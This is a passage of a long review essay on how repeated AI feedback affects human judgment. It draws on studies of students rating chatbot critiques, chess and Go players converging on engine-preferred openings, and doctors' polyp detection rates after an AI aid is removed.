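The measures of quality also favoured the students who kept the prompts. One was how often the system flagged a review as needing revision, and the prompts were meant to get students to fix the problems that led to flags. A student with sound judgment may also write a short, vague review, having seen at once that a practice question is badly designed but not bothered to explain why. Comparing students' ratings of the materials with their instructors' ratings would come closer to testing whether the students could tell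 good work from bad.

In a more recent experiment, *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* (2026), teaching assistants on a university course graded homework and then, in some cases, received an AI draft of feedback for the student. They always settled on a grade before seeing the draft, so their grades formed a semester-long record of independent evaluation. That record could have shown whether those who received drafts drifted toward stricter or more lenient grading, but the researchers instead studied how often the teaching assistants gave feedback, how good it was and what students thought of it. With 11 teaching assistants and four assignments, they could probably have detected only a large drift.

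### Do people grow more critical of their assistant?

In the model of repeated advice, each critique moves the writer by the same fraction of the remaining distance. That fraction should grow if she trusts her assistant more each year and shrink if she trusts it less, in which case her standards should settle sooner.

*Student Evaluation of Repeated AI Feedback Across a Semester of Writing* (Karjus, Leoste and Õun, 2026) contains the best record of how such opinions change. The study covered 283 first-year humanities students on an Estonian course about digital skills and AI. For each of 13 assignments, students wrote a short essay about a lecture and gave it to a chatbot of their choice, usually ChatGPT, with a prompt the course supplied. They then wrote a sentence or two on whether the feedback was useful.

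The researchers used a language model to classify 2,988 of these appraisals. It labelled 57 per cent positive, 9 per cent negative and the rest mixed. But the share that mainly praised the feedback for giving usable advice fell from 67 per cent on the first assignment to 43 per cent on the last. Complaints that the chatbot had misread the essay or the task peaked at 19 per cent on the twelfth assignment.

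These class-wide figures could have changed if satisfied students had stopped handing in work, but at least part of the change seems to have happened within individual students. When the researchers fitted a model that gave each student their own baseline, the odds of a positive appraisal fell by about 5.5 per cent with each assignment, or by half over the semester.

One explanation is that the students became better at judging feedback. By the end of the course, each student could have compared a dozen critiques with essays they knew well and learned to recognize generic advice. To notice that a chatbot has misread an essay, a student also has to check its comments against the text. Karjus and colleagues think students were probably judging whether the feedback was relevant and trustworthy, but they did not measure whether individual students got better at this.

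The researchers also say they cannot rule out fatigue. By December, students may be tired of hearing advice they found useful in September. After the fourth assignment, the course changed its prompt to make feedback more specific, and the feedback did refer more closely to each essay. But when the researchers compared equally specific feedback from before and after the change, students were more likely to call the later feedback generic or repetitive. The instructions also asked students whether there were mistakes or other problems, so naming one was an easy way to complete the task.

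Many students seem to have been losing interest. A detection program classed 8.5 per cent of the essays as likely AI-written on the first assignment and 40.3 per cent on the last. Students who did not write their own essays have little use for advice on them, and some may have had a chatbot write the appraisal too.

The program does not officially support Estonian, so the researchers tested it on 25 essays and blog posts by people and 25 texts by a language model. It classified all of them correctly. With only 25 human texts in the test, however, the program could still wrongly flag up to about 11 per cent of such texts, enough to account for every text it flagged in the first assignment. Errors at that rate could not account for all the texts flagged in the last assignment unless the students' own style had changed. Karjus and colleagues mention that possibility, since people who use AI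 for a long time may start to write like it. In that case, part of the rise in flagged texts would come from drift in the students' own writing.

Better judgment and fatigue can also occur together. A student might correctly predict that the next critique will resemble the last five, and so stop putting effort into the essay.

A reference set of critiques, instead of essays, could distinguish students who had become better judges from those who were only tired of feedback. Students would appraise the same critiques at the start and end of the course, and some of these would contain deliberate misreadings. Students whose judgment had improved would reject more of the flawed critiques and still accept the sound ones, while those who were only tired of feedback would reject more of both.

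The students' essays did not improve as their criticism grew. On nearly all assignments, they connected the lecture to their own experience but rarely questioned their views or considered alternatives. Whether a student had found the feedback helpful did not predict how deeply they reflected in their next essay. Students had little incentive to try harder, since graders did not mark depth separately and gave full marks to 70 per cent of the homework.

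Other people became more trusting with use. Judging by a count of phrases such as "you're right", participants in the news study agreed with the chatbot in 20.9 per cent of cases in the first session and 28.5 per cent in the last. Rani and colleagues also sorted participants by how their written comments changed, counting 18 who went from doubting the chatbot to trusting it and 8 who went the other way. This sorting was rough, since the paper quotes one participant's comment as an example of both growing scepticism and growing dependence. In the credit-rating studies, according to the Journal of Management Studies summary, people adjusted their ratings further towards the AI's as the sessions went on.

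The simplest explanation for the difference is that people respond to how good the advice is. The news chatbot was right about facts, and the credit-rating AI was more accurate than its users, who saw scores after each session. The Estonian students received opinions about essays from a chatbot that sometimes misread the essays, and they could not check whether its advice was good. The writer's situation is closest to theirs, so she may well become more critical of her assistant over the years.

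A writer could complain about her assistant every week and still come to dislike the sentences it criticizes. In Glickman and Sharot's experiment with faces, how often people deferred to an answer poorly predicted how much their own judgment shifted.

### What months of data support

| Study | Length | Comparison group without AI | What people did without AI help | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | One week, with a test a month later | Yes | Listed ideas and picked their best | Ideas slightly more alike, picking no worse |
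| Lee and colleagues | About two months in the early experiments | Not in the early experiments | Rated companies before seeing advice | Estimates closer to the AI's |
| Rani and colleagues | Four weeks | No | Judged whether news was real | Worse straight after AI use, no significant change two weeks after it |
| Darvishi and colleagues | Eight weeks | No, everyone began with AI | Reviewed other students' materials | Worse than students who kept the AI |
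| Karjus and colleagues | One semester | No | Appraised the AI's feedback | More critical |

These studies provide almost no direct evidence that people's tastes become more alike. The best evidence is that former ChatGPT users thought of more similar uses for a sponge, but two people can list the same uses and disagree about which is best. None of the studies reports whether users of one assistant came to rate the same works more similarly. Researchers could test a version of this question with the credit-rating data, because every participant rated the same 30 companies. But people who are learning to give correct answers should agree more anyway, so even a clear convergence would be weak evidence about taste.

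There is better evidence that standards shift. Over about two months, the estimates people recorded before seeing a system's advice moved towards the system's own estimates, as the model of repeated advice predicts. It is not known how much of this movement came from the advice, or whether it would happen where there is no correct answer to learn.

The studies have not found a lasting loss in people's ability to evaluate work alone, but they could easily have missed one. Liu and colleagues had 30 people in one group and 31 in the other, which gave them only about an even chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, and less chance of detecting a smaller one. In the news study, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the change in accuracy at the start of a session runs from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7. People's unaided judgment may therefore have stayed the same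 over the month or become much worse.

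## Chess and Go players who train with engines

Chess and Go players have gotten feedback from computers for years. Most use the same few engines, which are programs that play the game and evaluate positions. Professional matches ban engines, so every match game tests how well players do without them. Archives also preserve the moves of games played before strong engines existed, and researchers can use a modern engine to score moves from both periods. This gives them a long baseline that studies of AI assistants lack.

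### How an engine criticizes a move

An engine estimates each side's chance of winning from any position. It criticizes a move by comparing two of these estimates:

cost of a move = chance of winning after the engine's best move − chance of winning after the move played

Suppose the engine's best move would have given a player a 55 per cent chance of winning, but she chose one that left her with 51 per cent. Her move lost 4 percentage points, whereas the engine's move would have lost none.

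Chess engines such as Stockfish search huge numbers of continuations. Go has too many to search this way, so modern Go engines use neural networks to pick out promising moves and estimate who will win. In both games, players can review a finished game with an engine to see how much each move hurt their chances and what they should have played. Like an assistant's comments on a draft, this feedback evaluates work the player has already done, but it consists of numbers and moves, with no explanation in words.

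Players have good reason to trust engines. Riedl and Bogert (2024), in *Who Benefits from AI?*, calculate that at his peak Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the best chess player in history, would have won about 12 games in 1,000 against the engine Stockfish.

*How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023) describes a study by Gaessler and Piezunka of early chess computers, which western European players could use from 1977 and Soviet players only from 1989. The computers helped players who started out weaker and had few chances to train. But the computers could not yet match the best humans, so players used them more for practice games than for criticism of their play.

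In Go, the change was sudden. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. The public could not use AlphaGo, but in February 2017 an update to a program called Leela gave everyone an engine stronger than any professional. The open-source Leela Zero followed that October. *How Does AI Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2021), an early version of the same research, points out that professionals had not asked for these programs. DeepMind chose Go because it was complex, and Leela's developer wanted to learn how neural networks worked. The timing therefore had little to do with how professionals were playing, which makes the release of these engines close to a natural experiment.

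### Studying wins and studying losses

Riedl and Bogert used records from Lichess, a free chess website where anyone can ask Stockfish to analyse a finished game. The site shows whether someone requested an analysis but not who, so Riedl and Bogert studied games against bots, where the human player almost certainly made the request. Their data cover 403,010 games by 52,251 people, with at most 50 games per person. Playing 50 games took 53 days on average.

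Players asked for analysis of 21 per cent of the games they won and 11 per cent of the games they lost. The difference may reflect vanity, or people who are losing interest in chess may both play worse and study their games less. When Riedl and Bogert adjusted for signs of motivation, such as how often someone had been playing and how strong an opponent they had chosen, the preference for analysing wins mostly disappeared. In one version of the calculation, players were slightly more likely to analyse a loss than a win, and in another slightly less likely. In both, stronger players were more likely than weaker ones to analyse their losses.

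Lichess scores the accuracy of a player's moves in each game out of 100, and these players averaged 88. Before the adjustment for motivation, each loss a player analysed was associated with a rise of 0.05 points in later games, or one point for every 20 losses, and each win with a fall of 0.05. After the adjustment, both effects were zero. Riedl and Bogert conclude that the players who seemed to learn from the engine were more motivated and would have improved as much without it.

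This conclusion depends on how well the adjustment captures motivation, and the adjustment relies partly on whether a player had ever used the analysis feature before. Riedl and Bogert treat finding the feature as close to accidental, but keen players may find it sooner. Fifty games also give a player little time to improve at chess. The result is good evidence against assuming that everyone with access to criticism will benefit from it, but weaker evidence that criticism teaches nothing.

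The difference between wins and losses matters for the writer too. If she mostly shows her assistant the pages she is proud of, she may get a lot of critique but little about her real weaknesses. A study that only counted her sessions would not show this.

### Chess openings and 42 website updates

Analysis may have affected players' choice of opening (the first few moves of a game) even if it did not change how well they played. Players who had asked for more analysis were more likely to repeat an opening from one of their previous five games (p = 0.03). Going from one analysed game to ten raised the odds of a repeat by only about 8 per cent, and by somewhat more for stronger players.

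Players who narrow their range of openings become more alike as a group only if they settle on the same ones. To test for this, Riedl and Bogert used 42 updates to Lichess between late 2020 and mid-2023. They classed 24 as related to analysis because the release notes contained the word "analysis", and the other 18 as unrelated. If better analysis tools lead people to consult the engine more, and doing so leads them to the same openings, variety should fall after the analysis updates but not after the others.

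For each day, the researchers drew 100 games at random and calculated an index of variety, which falls when a few openings account for more of the games. They repeated the draw 100 times and took the average. They then compared the days before each update with the days after it, and did the same for 100 arbitrary dates. The table gives the changes, measured in standard deviations of the daily index.

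| Event | 15 days before and after | 30 days before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Updates that mention analysis | −0.14 | −0.27 |
| Other updates | +0.19 | +0.17 |
| Arbitrary dates | −0.06 (not significant) | −0.04 (not significant) |

Riedl and Bogert conclude that AI feedback caused the fall in variety, because the pattern fits the prediction and few players would have known that an update was coming. There are several reasons to be less sure than they are.

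An update whose notes mention analysis might only have fixed a bug, and the researchers do not report whether people analysed more games afterwards. The fall in the shorter window is barely significant (p = 0.043). The fall in the longer window is much clearer statistically, but there was an update every 22 days on average, so the period around one update often includes others. Oddly, variety rose after updates unrelated to analysis by about as much as it fell after the analysis-related ones. Riedl and Bogert suggest that the unrelated updates improved puzzles and lessons that expose players to a wide range of positions, but they did not test this. If updates can change variety for reasons other than analysis, such reasons could also explain some of the fall.

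The index may also cover only games against bots, although Riedl and Bogert describe it as covering the whole website. They exclude days with fewer than 100 games, but people play about three million games a day on Lichess, so an index of the whole website would have no such days.

### Better moves without the engine

Go provides stronger evidence, because the engines arrived suddenly and professionals' livelihoods depend on how they play. Choi and colleagues scored the first 30 moves of 24,973 professional games from 2015 to 2019. Before Leela's release, the average move lowered the player's chance of winning by 2.47 percentage points. Afterwards, the average loss was 0.756 points smaller, a fall of about 30 per cent. Players chose the engine's favourite move more often and made fewer mistakes that lowered their chance of winning by 10 points or more. Younger players improved most.

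Professionals might have improved in those years anyway. The 2021 version by Choi and colleagues therefore compares players from China and South Korea with players from Japan, where interest in Go engines was much lower. The Chinese and Korean players improved by 0.23 to 0.32 points more than the Japanese players. This is less than half the full gain, but Japanese professionals could use the engines too, so the comparison probably understates the effect.

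*Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2021) uses Go professionals doing military service in South Korea as a comparison group with almost no access to engines. South Korean men must serve for 18 to 24 months, usually confined to a base without a computer powerful enough to run an engine. The study analyses 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals between 2014 and early 2020. After Leela Zero's release, players outside the military made better moves, while those who were serving did not clearly improve.

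The comparison is imperfect because soldiers could play in at most one tournament a month, so they also missed ordinary practice, and a real improvement is harder to detect in fewer games. Still, the comparison between countries and the one within a country both suggest that the engines caused at least part of the gain.

Players barely improved between AlphaGo's victory and the release of Leela Zero, although they studied AlphaGo's games closely. Those games showed only the moves AlphaGo had played, while Leela Zero also displayed the other moves it had evaluated, each side's chance of winning after each one, and its predicted continuation of the game. Shin, Kim and Kim conclude that people learn from an AI's reasoning and not from its actions alone. But players could also use Leela Zero to analyze their own games, so their improvement after its release might have come from criticism of their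 own play. Either explanation suggests that an assistant's critiques of the writer's pages would affect her judgment more than reading the assistant's own prose would.

### Fewer opening patterns

As professionals improved, their openings became more alike. Go players usually begin in the corners of the board, where they follow standard patterns called *joseki*. A good pattern gives both sides an equal chance of winning, and players spent centuries refining a large stock of them. In *The dual edges of AI*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) tracked these patterns through 69,996 professional games from 2003 to 2021, defining a pattern as the first eight moves in a corner.

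Before 2017, the four most common patterns made up 8 to 13 per cent of all patterns played. Afterwards, their share rose to as much as 37 per cent. The pattern that became the most popular had almost never appeared before the engines, and soon accounted for 18.7 per cent.

The researchers also used a measure of concentration that economists apply to markets. It is the sum of the squares of all the patterns' shares:

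concentration = (share of pattern 1)² + (share of pattern 2)² + …

The result is also the chance that two patterns picked at random from that year's games are the same. It rose from about 0.005 (1 in 200) to 0.05 (1 in 20), as if players had gone from using 200 patterns equally often to using only 20.

The best players converged most. In 2021, the ten most common patterns accounted for 66.8 per cent of the patterns started by the top tenth of professionals, and 52.6 per cent of those started by the bottom tenth. Yaniv's experiments would suggest the opposite, because people who knew more about a subject gave advice less weight. But Yaniv's students received guesses from other students, whereas top Go players received advice from an engine that could beat them every time. Choi and colleagues add that engines don't explain their moves, so it takes an expert to work out how to follow them up.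 Leading professionals also had no better human to learn from. Expertise may therefore make people less likely to follow an adviser they consider their equal, but not one they consider far superior.

In *The dual edges of AI*, concentration stayed low for about 14 years, through the careers of several champions, then jumped just after the engines arrived. The engines are by far the most likely cause, although the paper has no comparison group and a fashion can also spread through professional Go when a champion wins with a new pattern and everyone copies it. The paper does not show how much each player learned directly from the engines and how much from rivals who had studied with them. The same uncertainty applies to the circle of friends who all consult one assistant.

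The convergence may also be limited to the part of the game that players can prepare. After the engines arrived, professionals spent less time on the standard patterns and more on later moves, where games diverge and preparation helps little. The researchers did not measure whether those later moves became more alike.

### Moves that are new and shared

Another large study of Go seems to contradict this. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021. They found that moves became both better and more novel after engines surpassed humans, and that novel moves tended to be better. They suggest that the engines encouraged players to break with tradition and explore.

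The two findings are compatible because novelty is how much play differs from past play, while diversity is how much players differ from one another. Suppose that 100 players use ten openings, with ten players to each. An engine then reveals an eleventh opening, and 60 of the players adopt it. Those 60 are playing an opening that nobody had used before, but two players picked at random are now far more likely to open the same way. This is roughly what happened with the pattern that rose from almost nothing to 18.7 per cent.

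Shin and colleagues' measure of novelty widens the gap between the two. They found the first move in each game that produced a sequence missing from their archive and subtracted its number from 60, so a game whose first new sequence appeared on move 7 scored 53. This treats the board as a whole. But a Go board has four corners, and even if players used only 20 patterns in each, the patterns could combine in 160,000 ways (20 × 20 × 20 × 20). A game can therefore count as novel almost from the start even if every corner is conventional.

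The link between novelty and quality may also come simply from copying engines. A player who copies a pattern that an engine has just discovered makes a move that is both new and good. The correlation would then reflect the engine's creativity rather than the player's.

Anyone who studies writing could make the same mistake. If the writer's stories are unlike anything she wrote five years ago, she may feel that her assistant has made her more original. But they may also have become more like the stories of its other users, and she can't tell by looking only at her own work.

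### Understanding or memory

Training with an engine can improve a Go player's moves without improving their judgment. The player may recognize what makes a position strong, or may only remember what the engine played there. Memory is enough in familiar positions, but the player needs understanding to cope with unfamiliar ones. Similarly, the writer may learn a standard, or may only learn to predict what the assistant will dislike.

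Shin and colleagues tested whether memorization could explain the improvement. They excluded moves that matched the engine's first choice, which players might have learned by heart, and found that the remaining moves had still improved. Moves made after a game had departed from anything in the archive had also improved, as had moves later in the opening, where memorized sequences ought to have run out. The researchers concluded that memorization was not the main explanation.

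Vazquez Nuñez, a competitive Go player and teacher, rejected this conclusion in *How Go Players Disempower Themselves to AI* (2026) and detailed the objections in a separate analysis, *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*. Go players memorize patterns for one corner at a time, not for the whole board. One of Vazquez Nuñez's practice games reached a position on move 7 that was not in a database of 80,000 games, but by move 36 both players had still made only moves they had memorized for that part of the board. Players' moves after a "new" position therefore reveal little about how they cope with the unfamiliar.

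Excluding the engine's first choices doesn't rule out memorization. Early in a game, an engine often rates more than ten moves as almost equally good, and strong players know many of them. A player who picks the engine's third choice may be relying on memory just as much as one who picks its first.

These objections are convincing criticisms of the tests, although they rest mainly on one player's experience of how people study. Memory remains a likely explanation for much of the improvement in the opening, but the objections don't show that it explains all of it.

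Vazquez Nuñez goes further and claims that players have improved only up to move 60, before the game's most important decisions. If so, professionals would have memorized openings without becoming better at Go. Vazquez Nuñez attributes this finding to a 2021 paper by Shin, Kim and Kim, but they number each player's moves separately and report gains in the first 50 moves "for each player". Two players alternate, so the gains last until about move 100 of the game. The average game in the data had 216 moves, so players improved through nearly half of it, well past the point where Vazquez Nuñez says the important decisions begin.

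The broader point still partly holds after the correction. Shin, Kim and Kim found no gain in each player's 51st to 140th moves. They suggest that positions at this stage are too complex and vary too much from game to game for players to learn from the engine's answers. People who can apply a lesson only in situations like the one where they learned it have gained something narrower than general judgment.

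The missing gain is uncertain for two reasons. The data stop in March 2020, less than two and a half years after Leela Zero's release, and difficult skills may take longer than that to learn. The measure could also hide an improvement. Vazquez Nuñez explains that a one-point mistake can reduce a player's chance of winning by 10 to 20 percentage points in a close game but hardly matters when one side is far ahead. If engine training has made openings more even, professionals now reach the middle of the game with closer scores, and each mistake there reduces their chance of winning by more, so they could be making smaller mistakes than before and still show no improvement.

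The evidence suggests that professionals have learned something from engines that they can use in games without them, and that this extends beyond the first 60 moves. But nobody has shown that they have become better at judging positions unlike those they studied. To find out, researchers could ask players who trained heavily with engines and players who did not to evaluate unfamiliar positions alone and explain their verdicts. Records of moves can't answer the question because they don't show how well a player understood her choices.

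Players may be poor judges of how engines affect their own play. In *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, Vazquez Nuñez describes an acquaintance who reached the top rank on a Go server and explained in detail how training with AI had improved his play. After looking through the games, Vazquez Nuñez concluded that the acquaintance had consulted an engine during every one. According to Vazquez Nuñez, players who do this often believe they are still making their own decisions and learning from them. This is one person's account of people who were breaking the rules, but it fits the experiments with writing assistants, where few people noticed how much the assistant had influenced them.

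### Games have winners

These games differ from the writer's work mainly in that a game has a winner. Go players can check an engine's advice by following it and seeing whether they win more often, and Choi and colleagues found that players who made better moves by the engine's measure won more. The writer has no similar way to check an assistant's opinion that a story should end sooner.

When players all abandon a weak opening, the variety they lose consisted partly of mistakes. Riedl and Bogert acknowledge that this could explain their own results, but they think it is not the full explanation because variety fell most among players who used the engine most. Those players would also be the first to learn which openings are weak, so the pattern does not settle whether it is the full explanation. In Go, the new patterns leave the two sides more evenly matched than the old ones did, so the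 convergence was an improvement. If thousands of novelists came to prefer the same kind of ending, nobody could say that the other endings had been errors.

Competition also speeds up convergence. A professional who ignores a better opening loses games and income, whereas a writer can ignore her assistant for years without any obvious penalty. Her standards might therefore change more slowly than a Go player's, or not at all. But players who misapply an engine's advice also lose games, which gives them a reason to reconsider it, while a writer who has absorbed a bad rule from her assistant may never find out.

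An engine also gives everyone the same evaluation of the same position. It does not remember its users or try to please them. Chess and Go therefore resemble the simplest version of the model of repeated advice, and they provide little evidence about assistants that adapt to each person. They also cannot show what happens when people lose an aid they relied on while working, as doctors sometimes do, because players in these tournaments never had an engine to consult during a game.

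## Professional skill after an aid is removed

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera on a flexible tube through a patient's large bowel and looks for polyps, growths on the bowel's lining. Some of these, called adenomas, can turn into cancer, so the doctor removes them. Many hospitals now have an AI aid that points out polyps during the examination. Two studies tested how well doctors did without the aid after a period of using it. One found a clear decline and the other found none.

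### What the aid marks and how researchers score doctors

The aid analyses the camera's picture as the doctor works. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical system, which recognizes the shape and structure of polyps and draws a green box on the screen around anything suspicious. It can mark only what the camera shows. The doctor still has to steer the camera behind every fold, decide whether a marked spot is a polyp, and remove it.

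The usual measure of a doctor's performance in colonoscopy is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy* (Spadaccini, Menini and colleagues, 2025) reports that this rate ranged from 7.4 to 52.5 per cent among 136 doctors in one large study, and that each additional percentage point was associated with about a 3 per cent lower risk of cancer. The paper also cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomized trials, in which the rate was 36.7 per cent without the AI aid and 44.7 per cent with it.

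The rate depends on the patients as well as the doctor:

detection rate = share of patients who have an adenoma × chance that the doctor finds one in such a patient

Suppose that 40 per cent of patients have an adenoma and that doctors detect adenomas in 70 per cent of those patients. The detection rate is then 28 per cent. It drops to 22.4 per cent if the doctors get worse and detect adenomas in only 56 per cent of those patients, or if the doctors are just as skilled but only 32 per cent of the next patients have an adenoma. These numbers are invented, but the drop is almost the same size as the one in the first study.

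### A decline in Poland

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on four Polish centres that introduced an AI aid in late 2021. From then on, the aid switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged about 28 years' experience. In the three months before the aid arrived, they found an adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4 per cent. In the three months afterwards, on days without the aid, they found one in 145 of 648, or 22.4 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

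However, the patients in the second period were slightly younger, which makes adenomas less likely, and more of them were men, which makes adenomas more likely. When the researchers adjusted for age, sex and worrying symptoms, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31 per cent lower than in the first period. But they adjusted for age only by whether patients were under 60, and other things had changed between the two periods too.

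Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022. This let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. These patients may have been less likely to have adenomas, and doctors may have hurried because they had more examinations to do. Zhou (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that the study did not report how long doctors spent looking, which can strongly affect how much they find.

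The results from days with the aid add to the doubt, because doctors then found an adenoma in 25.3 per cent of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved unaided a few months earlier. An aid that usually raises detection should have lifted them above their old rate, unless the patients had changed or the doctors had become less careful even with the aid on. Trattner calls the gap of 2.9 points between days with and without the aid a Tool-Removal Cost, but without the earlier record it would have looked like only a benefit of the aid.

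The study also had no comparison centres that never received the aid, and detection rates can fall even at centres without an aid. The American Gastroenterological Association's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* describes a trial of more than 334,000 colonoscopies in the US veterans' health system. Detection rose by 4 points at sites with the aid and fell slightly at sites without it.

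The study included only 19 doctors, so a few of them can strongly affect the result. The detection rate for the five women fell from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent, while the rate for the 14 men fell only from 25.2 to 22.4. The doctors found about as many advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, as they had before, but these are so rare that the true number could have risen or fallen by nearly half.

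### No clear change in Norway

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), thirteen doctors at three Norwegian clinics performed colonoscopies without AI assistance, then with it, then without it again. They aimed to do at least 100 in each phase. Six were experienced, with more than 1,000 previous colonoscopies, and seven had done between 100 and 1,000.

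The study covered 5,013 colonoscopies from November 2021 to June 2025. It measured how often doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, whether or not it was an adenoma. The doctors estimated the size by eye, using an instrument for scale.

The table compares the results with those from Poland. An odds ratio of 1 means no change between the two unaided periods. None of these odds ratios is adjusted for differences between patients.

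| Doctors | Before the aid | With the aid | Without it afterwards | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% | 0.70 (0.55–0.90) |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76–1.12) |
| Norway, 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79–1.34) |

The inexperienced doctors seem to have improved from 31.9 to 36.3 per cent, yet their odds ratio, which takes differences between doctors into account, is close to 1. The group's rate rose largely because the three doctors with the lowest rates did only 56 of its 476 colonoscopies in the last phase. If all seven doctors had kept their earlier rates, the group's rate would still have risen to 35.8 per cent.

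Differences between patients could have hidden a loss of skill. In the last phase, the inexperienced doctors' patients were older, with a median age of 61 instead of 56. Fewer had inflammatory bowel disease, and these doctors found polyps less often in patients with that disease. The doctors also had about 17 more months of practice on average, which should have made them better.

Among the experienced doctors, improvement through practice is less likely to have hidden a loss of skill, but the estimate is imprecise. Their rate began at 28.3 per cent, and an odds ratio between 0.76 and 1.12 puts the final rate between about 23 and 31 per cent. The result is therefore consistent with a fall almost as large as the one in the Polish study.

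### Why the results may differ

The two studies may not conflict. By a rough calculation, if the aid had affected experienced doctors equally in both countries, chance would produce a gap this large between the odds ratios about 8 per cent of the time. The Polish study also compared one autumn with one winter, so any seasonal difference in who comes for a colonoscopy would look like an effect of the aid.

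Pedersen and colleagues think the timing of the tests could explain the difference, if it is real. The Polish doctors were still using the aid on other days, whereas the Norwegians had given it up. A decline caused by relying on the aid might disappear once doctors stop using it.

Evidence from Japan does not fit this explanation well. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) covers three years at a hospital that had the aid in half its examination rooms. Doctors worked both with and without it, as in Poland, but their detection rate without it did not decline. Those who had started with high rates improved. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), notes that developers of the aid were on the research team. Three years of ordinary practice could also have offset a loss of skill.

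The choice of measure may matter too. If the Polish doctors mainly stopped noticing tiny adenomas, their detection rate would fall, but the Norwegian measure would not show this change because it excludes polyps under 5 millimetres.

The kind of growth doctors find can also matter more than how often they find one. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, noted that the Japanese doctors found 31 invasive cancers without the aid and 16 with it, in groups of equal size. They suggest that the aid may distract doctors with trivial polyps. Okumura's *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) argues that the aid mainly helps with small, subtle growths. The invasive cancers averaged about 2 centimetres across, so the difference more likely came from differences between the patients in the two groups.

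In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) concludes that the evidence does not establish how large any harm from relying on AI is or how long it lasts. The Polish result justifies testing for a loss of skill, but it is a poor estimate of the size of any loss.

### Which skills fade without practice

Psychologists studied skill decay long before hospitals had these aids. *Factors that influence skill decay and retention* (Arthur and colleagues, 1998) combined research on people who had learned a task and then stopped practising it. People lost more skill the longer they went without practice, and more on cognitive tasks than on physical ones.

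Airline pilots are closer to the writer's situation, because they keep flying while automation does part of the work. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner et al., 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. Their hand-flying skills were mostly intact, even if they seldom practised them. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation usually handles, such as tracking the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognizing that an instrument had failed. Their performance on these tasks was related to how much their minds wandered while the automation was on.

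Manual skills may also decline. Budzyń and colleagues, replying to letters about their study, cited 2016 research by Haslbeck and Hoermann as evidence that too much automation had weakened pilots' manual flying.

Office workers can forget procedures as well. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used a non-AI automated system for more than a decade. When they lost access to it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

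### Forgetting, reduced vigilance and never having learned

The accountants had once known how to do the work but forgot it through disuse. Forgetting is unlikely to explain the Polish doctors' results, because they had decades of experience, the study lasted only months, and they still did nearly half of their later colonoscopies without the aid.

Reduced vigilance fits them better. A person with reduced vigilance still has the skill but is less attentive or makes less effort. This can happen within days and pass just as quickly. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to the aid become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less across the screen when the aid was on. In another experiment, people reading breast X-rays detected less when they expected help. The drop in persistence after a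 few minutes with a chatbot, described earlier, may be a similar effect.

Doctors may also shift their attention to other tasks rather than reduce it. In a letter with the same title as the Polish study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call this "skill reallocation". If the aid reliably spots polyps, a doctor may put less effort into scanning the picture and more into exposing hidden parts of the bowel or deciding what a growth is. Van de Sande and colleagues consider this harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the aid is absent or wrong, and recommend some practice with the aid turned off.

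Either kind of change could explain why the Norwegian doctors showed no clear decline. Once the aid was permanently removed, they had to do all the looking themselves. But nobody measured the Polish doctors' attention, so reduced vigilance remains a guess.

People may also score low without the aid because they never learned the skill. Comparing their scores with their own earlier ones would not reveal this, so researchers must compare them with people who trained without the aid. Lenharo describes an experiment by the AI company Anthropic in which 52 software engineers did a basic coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz about what they had learned, the AI group averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent.

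New doctors who had trained with the polyp aid did better unaided than those who had trained without it. Orzeszko and colleagues compared three doctors of each kind, using the first 1,000 colonoscopies that each did unaided after training. The AI-trained doctors found an adenoma in 35.5 per cent of patients and the others in 30.3 per cent. The AI-trained doctors also spent about a minute longer looking, perhaps because the frequent alerts had got them used to examining the bowel slowly. However, with only three doctors in each group, the AI-trained ones may simply have been more careful to begin with.

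The two aids also leave different amounts of work to the learner. An engineer can accept code without working out why it is correct, but a trainee who sees a green box still has to look at what is inside it.

Failing to learn a skill does harm only while people still need that skill. In Tanner's *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (2026), the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls worrying that younger colleagues who had trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open a patient's abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen or 20 years later, he says, surgeons can handle many of those complications without opening the abdomen.

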